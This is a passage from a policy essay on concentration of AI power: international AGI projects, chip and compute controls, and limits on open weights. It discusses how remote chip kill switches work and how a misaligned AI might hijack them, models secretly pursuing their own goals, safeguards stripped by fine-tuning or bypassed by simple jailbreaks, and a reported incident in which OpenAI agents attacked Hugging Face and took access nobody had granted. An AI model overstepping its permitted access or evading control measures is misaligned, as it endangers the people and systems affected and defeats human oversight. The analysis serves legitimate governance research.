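Another proposal is to restrict the project's right to make money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. These limits would help against a project that gained influence gradually and legally, since journalists and courts could notice the spending. They would do much less if the officials enforcing them wanted to use the project themselves.

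Weight-sharing comes closer to answering the authors' question. They propose it for a leading developer that still has competitors. The leader would have to sell those competitors the weights of any model trained with at most a tenth of the effective compute used for its best one. Effective compute takes account of better algorithms as well as more chips. A competitor with its own data centre could keep using its copy even if the leader later broke the rule. But the leader could stop selling new models, and if it was improving quickly, the old ones would soon be far behind. Each copy would also be another target for thieves. And companies that can build on such a model are close to being frontier developers themselves, so weight-sharing limits power best when the project is not really the only one.

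Official oversight can weaken without any change in the law. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at CAISSI, an AI safety centre and independent division of the US Commerce Department, were asked to report informally to a White House office. The article relies on unnamed sources, and informal reporting does not prove that anybody altered a finding. But such an arrangement could give a president influence over a body that was supposed to be independent.

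### MacAskill's international project

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes giving other countries some of the means to stop a project. His plan, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), is based on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and would ban frontier training outside the project. Other countries, including China, could join later.

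Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and Hadshar, gives the clearest reason for involving several governments. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that if AI systems improved themselves fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become powerful enough to be, in effect, a world government. They think a private company is the least likely to become one, because its own government has much more force and could take it over. No higher authority could do the same to a government's own project, so they want other governments to share control. They argue only that this scenario makes an international project more desirable, which is consistent with Hadshar's doubts about centralising.

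MacAskill would give the United States 52 per cent of the votes, so it could take most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. With nine founders, the United States would need the support of at least five others, and any four of the others could block a major decision. The United States could also block one by itself, because the other countries would together hold less than two-thirds of the votes.

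This protection is weaker in the full draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. The draft requires two-thirds of the votes for a major decision, but not the founders' separate agreement. It also lets companies buy non-voting shares from the 23 per cent set aside for later investors. If companies bought all of those shares and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, enough to make even major decisions alone. MacAskill warns that many of his details are probably wrong, and a clearer voting rule could fix this one, but small drafting choices could remove a check that the whole plan depends on.

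The physical safeguards are more original. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders from every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model weights so that nobody could unlock them without the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. MacAskill suggests Shamir's secret sharing, a standard method of dividing a secret. For nine founders of whom six must agree, it would work like this:

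1. The project chooses a polynomial of degree five whose constant term is the secret key.
2. It gives each founder a different point on the curve.
3. Any six points determine the polynomial, and so reveal the key.
4. Five points are not enough, because for every possible key there is a polynomial that passes through all five.

Splitting the key is a much better check on a powerful project, since the United States could not use its votes to make up for a missing piece. But the project has to decrypt a model to run it. Encryption still protects other copies after that, but it cannot by itself stop somebody who controls the computers from misusing the running one. The kill switches are meant to prevent this, though they would have to work against a government that controlled the buildings they were in. MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept kill switches. Lukas Finnveden,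 another researcher, suggested to him that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy its own.

The plan accepts some risk of misalignment in return for more control. MacAskill wants training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. He admits this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks it would be worthwhile if the project could then stop at crucial moments. Countries that kept training their own frontier models would lose access to AI-related trade, which might persuade them to stop or give them another reason to race.

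MacAskill acknowledges that the project would also not represent most of humanity. He and Hadshar reply that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people improves representation by eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one. This is a reason to worry most about autocracy, but it would do little to reassure people in the excluded countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* acknowledges that AGI has higher stakes and more important military uses than satellites did. The United States would therefore give up more than it did in the 1960s, and its partners would have more to lose if it broke the agreement.

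MacAskill still tentatively thinks an international project is the best feasible option, but he has become more hesitant. He now thinks it more likely that improvements in software alone will produce only a muted intelligence explosion, and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. Either would weaken the case for such a drastic step.

### Safety features and secrecy in a national project

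Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make an AI project run by the US government safer if one is going to exist, without arguing for or against centralising. In her proposal, Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with the legal power to approve or forbid each new stage of training. One model is the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can be from the same party. Before each stage of training, the technical teams would have to show that continuing was safe, and the board could let them proceed only by a supermajority.

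Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, as workers on a Toyota production line can when they see a fault. More senior staff would have to approve a longer pause. Auditors would check whether the project was following its own rules, and a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet produce conclusive evidence that a very advanced model is safe, so a project that followed these rules would probably have to stop at some point.

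These are stronger protections against misalignment than MacAskill describes. But Hastings-Woodhouse treats power concentration as beyond the scope of her paper, and her plan does less to prevent it. She suggests that the project might accept a higher chance of power concentration than of losing control of AI. She also wants plans for responding to a coup by people inside the project, which might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention. That could work against a rogue director, but not if the president were leading the coup, because the president commands the armed forces. The foreign partners in MacAskill's plan would have some means of resisting an American president, but they would be less useful for noticing that a model was deceiving its developers. A careful government could combine the two plans, although giving more people the power to stop the project would also slow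 it down.

Both plans would keep a great deal secret, and Daniel Kokotajlo thinks secrecy makes both risks worse. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. In *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical*, a 2025 post, he predicted that a developer would by default conceal its most capable systems while using them to automate its own research. Only a small group would know what the systems could do. Few alignment experts could look for mistakes, and the people most invested in continuing would be making the decisions. That group could also choose the AI's goals before the public or most of the government knew there was a choice to make.

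His argument applies to a secretive company as well as to a government project, but a single project would remove the rivals who might otherwise reveal how far AI had advanced. The Manhattan Project gives his argument some support. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several of its scientists later blamed its lack of caution on mistaken beliefs about German and Soviet progress. Outsiders can't correct such a mistake if they don't know the project exists.

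A project would have good reason to keep its weights and training methods secret, since publishing them could help thieves and less careful developers. It could still publish what its models can do, how it tests them and what goals it trains them to have, which would answer much of Kokotajlo's objection. The existing rules for American defence projects might not require enough disclosure. The Pentagon's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, and the findings become public within 60 days, but officials can leave out anything that would threaten national security. In an AGI project, that exception could cover most of what the public needed to know.

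### Is centralisation inevitable?

Some supporters of a single project argue that AI development will be centralised anyway, so people should work on a good version now. Hadshar and Davidson agree that this would follow if centralisation were inevitable, but they reject the three main reasons for thinking it is.

Rising costs are the simplest of these. If a frontier model becomes expensive enough, perhaps only one organisation will be able to afford it, though high costs can lead to few developers without necessarily leading to one. Suppose the total revenue from AGI is *R* and training it costs each developer *C*. Two developers that share the revenue equally both profit if *R*/2 is greater than *C*, so a second has a reason to enter whenever revenue is more than double the cost. This calculation leaves out research, running costs and price cuts, which could be large, and equal shares are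 unlikely. Competition law also works against monopolies.

A rapid intelligence explosion is harder to dismiss, because the leading developer could pull so far ahead that nobody could challenge it. Hadshar and Davidson are very concerned about this. They think outside oversight, cheap public access and weight-sharing could make such a lead very unlikely if governments implemented them well. Governments would have to act before the leader became too strong, and probably before there was proof that these measures were needed.

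Finally, national security concerns could lead the US government to take over AI development. The government can get much of what it wants without a merger, through defence contracts and security rules. In *Soft nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argue that government consolidation is legally, politically and practically unlikely. They contrast nuclear research in the 1940s with the AI industry, which has more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants. They expect the government to gain influence over the companies gradually instead.

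Centralisation is possible but not inevitable, and a crisis could change the politics quickly. That is a good reason to work out the details of a safer project in advance, but a weaker reason to campaign for one, because a campaign could also make a bad version more likely.

### What governments have done

No government had announced a single AI project by early December 2026. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The US government has since increased its influence over AI companies but has left them separate.

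The most coercive step came in February 2026, in a dispute over the military's use of Anthropic's models. According to the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company change its terms, then designated it a supply chain risk, according to jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* The Act, passed in 1950, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a president might be able to use it to reserve the necessary computing power for one project. This would effectively ban frontier training elsewhere without the government buying any company, though it is doubtful that a president could do it without Congress or the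 courts.

The government has also considered becoming a part-owner. In June, President Trump said it might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). The following month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that each leading company should give American sovereign funds 5 per cent of its shares, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). Stakes of this size would leave the companies separate but give the government a financial interest in the success of firms it is also supposed to restrain.

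Some proposals for public ownership are not motivated by worries about safety or China. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) suggests turning the companies into national laboratories under democratic control if investors abandon them. Adam Thierer opposes government ownership and central management in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), observing that every major technological revolution eventually prompts calls for such controls.

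More recent American policy has favoured having many AI companies. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'* that in November the Trump administration was planning to name more than two dozen "national champions" and help them sell abroad. The Cairo Review had concluded in June that the United States was not close to formally nationalising AI, but was coming to treat the leading developers like defence contractors, which are privately owned and closely supervised by the government. It said a crisis could change this, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a major training run that officials discovered too late.

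The Chinese government has less need to take over AI companies than its political system might suggest, because it can already steer them through registration rules, state contracts and access to computing power. Seizing a leading laboratory could also drive away the researchers who make it valuable. A single American project would put pressure on China to centralize anyway. If China responded by merging its own developers, the United States would have given up competition at home and lost some of the extra time that was supposed to justify doing so.

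## Controls on chips and computing power

A government could reduce the number of frontier developers without merging any companies, by controlling the chips they depend on. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* why chips are easier to control than any other input to AI. They favour using compute to govern AI, though they disagree about which methods are desirable, and they are unusually frank about how it could go wrong. Five of the 19 authors worked at OpenAI, which would be affected by any such controls.

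### Why compute is a convenient point of control

Developers need data, algorithms and compute to make a model. Data, algorithms and finished models are information, which people can copy and send anywhere at almost no cost. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects, so officials can count them, measure how fast they run and withhold them from a company. A frontier training run is also hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of electricity.

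A few companies dominate the design of these chips, their manufacture and the production of the lithography machines that print circuits onto them, so a government with influence over those companies can affect buyers everywhere. This makes control practical, but it also means that power over compute is concentrated before any regulator gets involved. Sastry and colleagues saw no sign in 2024 that compute providers were using this power for political purposes, though they thought that might change.

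### Four instruments and who gains authority

Reporting rules create the least authority. A developer, or the cloud company renting it the chips, has to tell the government about any training run above a certain size, but the rules don't let officials stop it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The main danger of reporting is that the information leaks. Rivals could learn how much a model cost to make, which might intensify the race to build AI, and a central store of such secrets would attract thieves.

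Export controls let the exporting country's government decide which foreign buyers can have chips, and the people most affected can't vote that government out. Officials usually can't see what a buyer does with a chip after delivery, so they refuse whole countries or companies, which also shuts out scientists with harmless projects.

Allocation goes further, because the state decides who gets compute at home as well as abroad. It can spread power, for example by giving universities cheap access to chips, as in the research commons that Konwinski wants. But officials who ration chips can also decide which companies survive. China has come close to this. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that in August the Chinese government began letting ByteDance and Tencent import limited numbers of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, one licence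 at a time. Companies that depend on such licences have a strong reason to keep officials happy.

Remote enforcement would give somebody the most direct control. Sastry and colleagues describe how it could work:

1. The manufacturer adds a small secure processor to each AI chip, which stores a digital certificate.
2. A regulator decides what the chip's owner may do with it and renews the certificate from time to time.
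3. If the certificate expires, the chip slows down or stops.

Whoever controls the certificates could shut down a data centre in another country without sending an inspector or going to court. Chips could limit this power by starting a large training run only when several parties have signed for it, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. This would stop a reckless developer, or a single government, from acting alone. But as Sastry and colleagues point out, it would also let any one of those parties block a technical advance. The veto would be a good check on a project that is too powerful, but a government could also use it to hold back a critic or a competitor.

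### The dangers that supporters of compute governance acknowledge

Sastry and colleagues warn that compute governance can "prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes". One danger is regulatory capture. Another is that centralised power has historically made it easier for governments to suppress dissent, make bad economic decisions and lose touch with the facts. This evidence comes from political history in general, because hardly anyone had governed compute when they wrote, so it is a reason for caution but doesn't show how likely the worst outcomes are.

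Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals or a misaligned AI system could hijack a mechanism for disabling chips remotely. An off-switch meant to prevent an AI takeover could therefore make one easier, for instance by letting the AI disable the computers people were using to resist it. Sastry and colleagues think remote enforcement may be worth having only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

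They propose five safeguards:

- Governments should leave small-scale computing alone. Data-centre AI chips were less than 1 per cent of the high-end chips made in 2022, so there is no need to monitor laptops or games consoles.
- Regulators should collect as little private information as possible. New technology might let them learn only whether a training run complied with the rules.
- Controls that act in advance should be for harms too large for anyone to compensate afterwards.
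- Regulators should review their thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year.
- The law should limit what regulators can demand and from whom, and should provide for public comment before a rule takes effect, protection for whistleblowers, internal inspectors, public reports and appeals to the courts.

The last of these limits the agency's power the most, because it gives outsiders some means of resisting the agency. The others mostly limit how many people the agency interferes with.

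### Does a threshold restrain large developers or shield them?

Many proposals exempt small developers by covering only training runs above a certain size. The effect on competition depends on what the rule requires and how much a run of that size costs.

Sastry and colleagues estimate that a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have cost at least $100 million in early 2024. Their own assumptions give a higher figure. They have an H100, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, performing up to 990 trillion operations a second, running at 30 per cent of that speed and renting for about $5.60 an hour. The cost is then

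10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (990 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.3 × 3,600) × $5.60 ≈ $520 million.

Under the same assumptions, the $100 million is roughly the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4, which took about a fifth as many operations. At either cost, only large companies would reach the threshold.

Suppose, using invented figures, that every developer above the threshold has to pay $5 million for an outside safety review. A company spending $50 million on training is below the threshold and pays nothing. One that has just reached it pays about 1 per cent of its training budget, and one spending $2 billion pays 0.25 per cent. The rule restrains large developers a little and gives them hardly any protection from smaller competitors.

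Then suppose that the price of computing falls to an eighth of what it was. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations now costs $65 million, so the company spending $50 million is close to the threshold, and the review would add almost 8 per cent to the cost of crossing it. The largest companies have moved on to much larger runs, so the fee is a tiny share of their costs. The rule hasn't changed, but it has started to protect them from smaller competitors. If the rule required developers to get permission instead of a review, it would protect the largest companies from the start.

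Raising the threshold as computing gets cheaper would exempt small developers again. But algorithms also improve, so developers need fewer operations each year to reach a given level of ability. Models as capable as those that prompted the rule would soon fall below even the old threshold, and further below a higher one. Sastry and colleagues say how much this matters depends on whether the danger comes from a model's absolute ability or from its ability relative to other models.

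Power concentration depends mostly on who is ahead, so a threshold that rises with the frontier would keep the leading companies under scrutiny. But a misaligned model might be dangerous once it reaches a certain level of ability, however capable other models are, so a rising threshold would let more and more developers build one unobserved. A threshold based on a company's size, like the $500 million one in California's SB 53, would be less affected by falling prices, but it would also let smaller companies build such a model unobserved. No single threshold works for both risks for long, which is a good reason to hold the annual reviews and not to rely on thresholds alone.

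### What counting compute can miss

Thresholds also assume that compute is a good guide to danger. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that officials chose compute because chips are easy to count and then lost sight of the harms they wanted to prevent. Executive Order 14110 cited chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats, but it covered models mainly based on the number of operations used to train them.

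Gupta and Reddie point to military systems that need very little compute. Ukraine's armed forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models and run them on processors roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, is meant for training a model to find the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Chinese companies have also trained strong general models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with the export rules.

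The military examples are persuasive about weapons but less relevant to misalignment. A small model that recognises radar equipment has no plans and won't resist being switched off. An AI takeover would probably need a system with broad abilities, which still takes a very large training run, so compute is a better guide to the risk of misalignment than to the risk from weapons. Officials had noticed part of the difficulty with weapons, since the executive order, according to Sastry and colleagues, used a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained on biological sequences. DeepSeek-R1 is a more serious problem for anyone hoping that chip controls will limit the number of frontier developers.

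Gupta and Reddie also argue that if the rules define the danger as infrastructure, the companies that own the infrastructure get more say over the rules, and a debate about security turns into a negotiation over investment and trade. They trace this through the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and which would have limited how much compute many countries could buy. When the Trump administration announced four months later that it would scrap the rule, it cited burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy and did not address the weapons the rule was supposed to prevent. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy H200 chips in return for a share of the revenue.

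Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that the easing followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. This is decent evidence that a chip company influenced the policy, but not that counting compute gave it that influence, since large companies lobby over all kinds of rules. Companies with a stake in infrastructure also want different things. Nvidia profits from selling chips to China, while Amodei, whose company uses vast numbers of chips, wants to keep the controls.

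Gupta and Reddie would rather judge a system by what people intend to do with it or what it can already do, using tests that experts keep up to date. This would catch a small but dangerous model and could leave a large harmless one alone. But designing the tests and deciding which systems have failed takes more judgement than counting operations, so the testers could end up with a lot of power.

### American chip policy in late 2026

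The United States has controlled exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but the strictness of those controls has changed several times. Until January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, presumed that it would refuse applications to sell H200 chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. In July 2026, the department eased controls on exports to the United Arab Emirates.

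BIS then tightened policy sharply with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November and covers Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries instead of importing them. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide a significant amount of compute to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Online shops and social media companies can still use the chips to recommend products and posts. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials think buyers are more likely to pass the chips on.

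The amount that counts as significant is quite small. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 working with 16-bit numbers scores about 990 × 16, or 15,840, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. At 30 per cent of full speed, these would take about 14 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The rule therefore affects many companies that are far from training a frontier model.

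The rule also falls short of the safeguards Sastry and colleagues wanted. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the department issued it without first asking for comments, under a procedure that agencies often reserve for emergencies. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, but the rule is already in force. The department may have hurried because advance notice would have given buyers time to stockpile chips. BIS (2026) said that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the president. The commerce secretary can also add countries to the list after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser. A few people close to the president therefore have considerable discretion over who can build large data centres abroad.

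Politics seems to have affected the timing. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Huang, who resigned in November. The scandal included reports that some Nvidia chips may have been diverted to China. Nvidia had apparently helped to loosen the controls in January but was unable to prevent much tighter ones ten months later, which counts against the idea that infrastructure owners always get the policies they want.

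Permission to export does not guarantee that chips will arrive. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, to China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the previous quarter. According to Reuters, she did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

Congress may also require chips to have some of the technology that remote enforcement would need. The Chip Security Act would make exporters check that chips have not gone to a forbidden destination, for example by inspecting them or using signals from the chips. As of late November, negotiators were considering adding it to the annual defence bill. The Commerce Department would choose the method of checking and have up to a year to impose it (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).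 The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements potentially infeasible. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could track its chips (Newsroom America, 2026, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*).

Location checks on chips are part of the nonproliferation strategy that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025. Knowing where a chip is gives a government much less power than being able to switch it off. But once chips have to report their location, a later government could find it easier to add an off-switch.

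### Holding back China and reducing misalignment

Almost all of this policy is about China. In the November rule, BIS gives weapons development, cyber-espionage, cyberattacks, theft of algorithms and disinformation as examples of threats, all of which a hostile government would carry out deliberately. Misalignment is a different problem, and American companies are as likely to cause it as Chinese ones. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without needing a foreign data centre.

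In the five newly restricted countries, the rule exempts chips for companies based in the United States if the exporter files reports, so an American company could equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor would need. The rule could help to stop smuggling, but it does not slow the leading developers, and it gives American companies a larger share of the world's compute.

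Chip controls could still help with misalignment indirectly. Besides the time that a lead over China might provide, they could keep most of the world's advanced chips within one government's reach, making it easier for that government to enforce a cap on everyone's training runs. But such a cap would depend on China continuing to need American technology. Sastry and colleagues warned that denying a country chips would encourage it to build a separate supply chain, which nobody else could use to govern its AI. James reports that Chinese-made chips already dominated the country's market when the H200s arrived in August. The longer the controls push China towards its own chips, the less influence the United States will have over Chinese training runs if it later wants both countries to slow down.

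## Restricting open weights and the spread of capable models

Chip controls mainly affect who can train a strong model. They matter less once a developer has published the weights, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. People who want to keep dangerous capabilities in few hands therefore often want to limit publication too. But many critics of concentrated power see open weights as one of the best protections against it, so restricting them creates an unusually direct conflict between guarding against misaligned AI and preventing concentrated power.

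### What publication makes irreversible

A company that runs a model on its own computers can train it to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and watch for customers who seem to be planning something dangerous. If these protections fail, the company can suspend a customer or withdraw the model.

Publishing the weights gives up most of this. The filters and the monitoring are separate systems, and people who download the model don't have to run them. The refusal training comes with the weights, but users can remove it by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on their own examples. Two committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives put the cost of stripping the safeguards from a strong Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing, in a report published in November 2026 (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

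People can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which users did this while adapting a model for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often failed to detect the change.

A developer that regrets releasing a model's weights can take down its own copy, but not the copies on other people's computers. Licences also give it little control. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people in China allegedly used its models for military purposes anyway, according to Özcan and colleagues. In Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), more than 270 companies and other organisations that support open weights concede that nobody can easily trace or reverse modified versions of a released model.

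### Misuse and misalignment as reasons for restriction

The argument from misuse is that some people would like to cause enormous harm but lack the skill, and a capable model without safeguards could supply it. Recent evidence about cyberattacks makes this argument more persuasive than it was a year ago. In spring 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. It released the model only to selected defenders. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI also had strong cyberattack abilities. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time.

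Fasano and colleagues published this on the website of Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. But an American government centre also tested GLM-5.3 and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. As evidence of real attacks, the House chairmen cite public reports that somebody broke into several large South Korean banks in the autumn using an open-source hacking tool that ran on a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer.

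A misaligned model can do harm even if no user is malicious. Suppose a developer learns six months after a release that its model has been secretly pursuing a goal of its own. The developer can switch off a closed model, find the fault and train a replacement, but if the weights are public, it can only warn people, because no one can withdraw or correct every copy. Some people will ignore the warning, and others won't know that it applies to them, because somebody has renamed the model and built it into another product.

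This argument has limits that the misuse argument doesn't share. Being able to withdraw a model helps only if people notice the problem while they can still act. Keeping weights closed also doesn't prevent harm before release, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were under their developer's control at the time, at least officially. An open model well behind the best closed ones would also have trouble taking over if other people had stronger, aligned systems, whereas a terrorist needs only a model capable enough for the attack. The misalignment case for restriction is therefore strongest for models at or near the frontier, while misuse could justify restricting models some way behind it.

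### The three levers in *Superintelligence Strategy*

The best-known plan for nonproliferation is mostly about misuse. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare advanced AI to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which sold training data to AI developers. They expect the great powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any project that makes a bid for dominance. Such threats would not work on terrorists, so states have to limit what terrorists can get hold of. The paper proposes three levers:

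- Compute security means knowing where advanced chips are and keeping them from smugglers. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, and inspectors would check that the chips were still there.
- Information security means protecting model weights and research ideas from terrorists and from employees who might leak them.
- AI security means building safeguards into the models that the public can use, and checking the identity of people who need dangerous knowledge for legitimate work, such as virologists.

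Limits on open weights are part of information security. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to agree not to release the weights of any model above certain capability thresholds, such as one with the skills of an expert virologist. They think releasing such a model publicly may be much more dangerous than a rival superpower stealing it, because a superpower is far less likely than a terrorist to start a pandemic.

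They also have practical reasons for being relaxed about superpowers obtaining model weights. Keeping weights safe from the most capable states could take years of extreme effort. At most American AI companies, a double-digit percentage of researchers are Chinese nationals, and driving them out would hurt the companies more than it helped.

The plan would concentrate less power than its comparison with nuclear weapons suggests. It does not restrict weaker open models, and Hendrycks and colleagues advise against any superpower trying to be the only state with capable AI. They also prefer legal liability to licensing, because they doubt that most government agencies know enough about AI to choose the right safeguards.

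But the red line could cover much more than virology. Frontier models are general, and one that is good enough at science to be very useful may well have expert skills in virology. Unless developers find a reliable way to leave such skills out, a ban on publishing models that have them could eventually become a ban on publishing any frontier model. Identity checks also let a developer decide which scientists deserve full access, which is the kind of power that Howard and Konwinski object to.

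Hendrycks and colleagues treat loss of control separately. For that danger they mostly recommend better methods of controlling models, isolating them from the internet and monitoring them. They don't argue that a ban on open weights would prevent an AI takeover, so people who want a ban for that reason have to rely on the argument about withdrawal and correction.

### Resilience as the alternative

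The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject nonproliferation in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society roughly as electricity and the internet did, with people remaining in control. They doubt that export controls, licences or bans on open weights can work for long, because the knowledge needed to build good models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. Criminals can ignore a licensing rule, so a government determined to enforce one would need increasingly harsh measures.

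They also worry that restricting open weights creates risks even while it works. With fewer models on the market, more products depend on each one, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one model can exploit it in all the products that use it. Their example is the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Everybody would also rely on the same safeguard, and if someone leaked the weights or the developer's alignment method failed, there might be few other defenses.

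Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, which they divide into four kinds of work for governments. The first is protecting institutions that AI might weaken, such as a free press. The second is building up expertise and funding research on risks. The third is developing warning systems and specific defences, and protecting whistleblowers. The fourth includes open model releases, more competition and having several regulators instead of one. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these steps might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they recommend them only cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course.

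Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restriction, but they concede that defending against superintelligence would mean concentrating power, whereas defending against people who abuse AI means spreading it. They call this tension inescapable, and they side with spreading power because they consider uncontrollable superintelligence a speculative risk. They argue that a system that misunderstood its instructions or lacked common sense would fail at minor tasks long before anybody gave it access to important ones. The July 2026 attack is a problem for this argument because OpenAI's agents obtained access that nobody had given them. But the attack was not out of control for long, and Narayanan and Kapoor never claimed that AI would be free of accidents.

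Copies of an open model can also share a flaw, so open weights protect better against dependence on one company than against dependence on one training run. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) counts 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. These versions have many owners but derive from a few original models. If one of those originals were misaligned, some of the problem could survive in the versions derived from it.

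Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in 2026, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute replying to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson mostly accepted their view of AI's economic effects. But he thought that AI's dangers were abnormal, because they can surprise even its developers, and that this justified extraordinary restrictions on what companies may sell.

In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan say that a government measure is more extraordinary if it acts before any harm occurs, if it restricts people who would not themselves cause the harm, and if it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They concede that such measures are sometimes justified, but think they are likely to escalate. Export controls on chips are fairly modest. But open models are only months behind the best closed ones, and anyone can pay to use many of the closed ones. A government that seriously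 wanted to stop the spread would have to restrict both, and then perhaps decide what scientists could publish. The same reasoning could apply to later powerful technologies.

They support this with the history of encryption. The US government once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. They also point out that security researchers have long had free tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match, and that defenders came to benefit from them.

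The analogy is more reassuring for software, where defenders can issue a fix within days, than for biology. In a July 2026 post, Amodei argued that a capable model might quickly help someone weaponise a virus, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even if everything went well. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA now. Their argument supports screening, but whether screening is enough depends on how much of the practical skill a future model could replace, which nobody knows yet.

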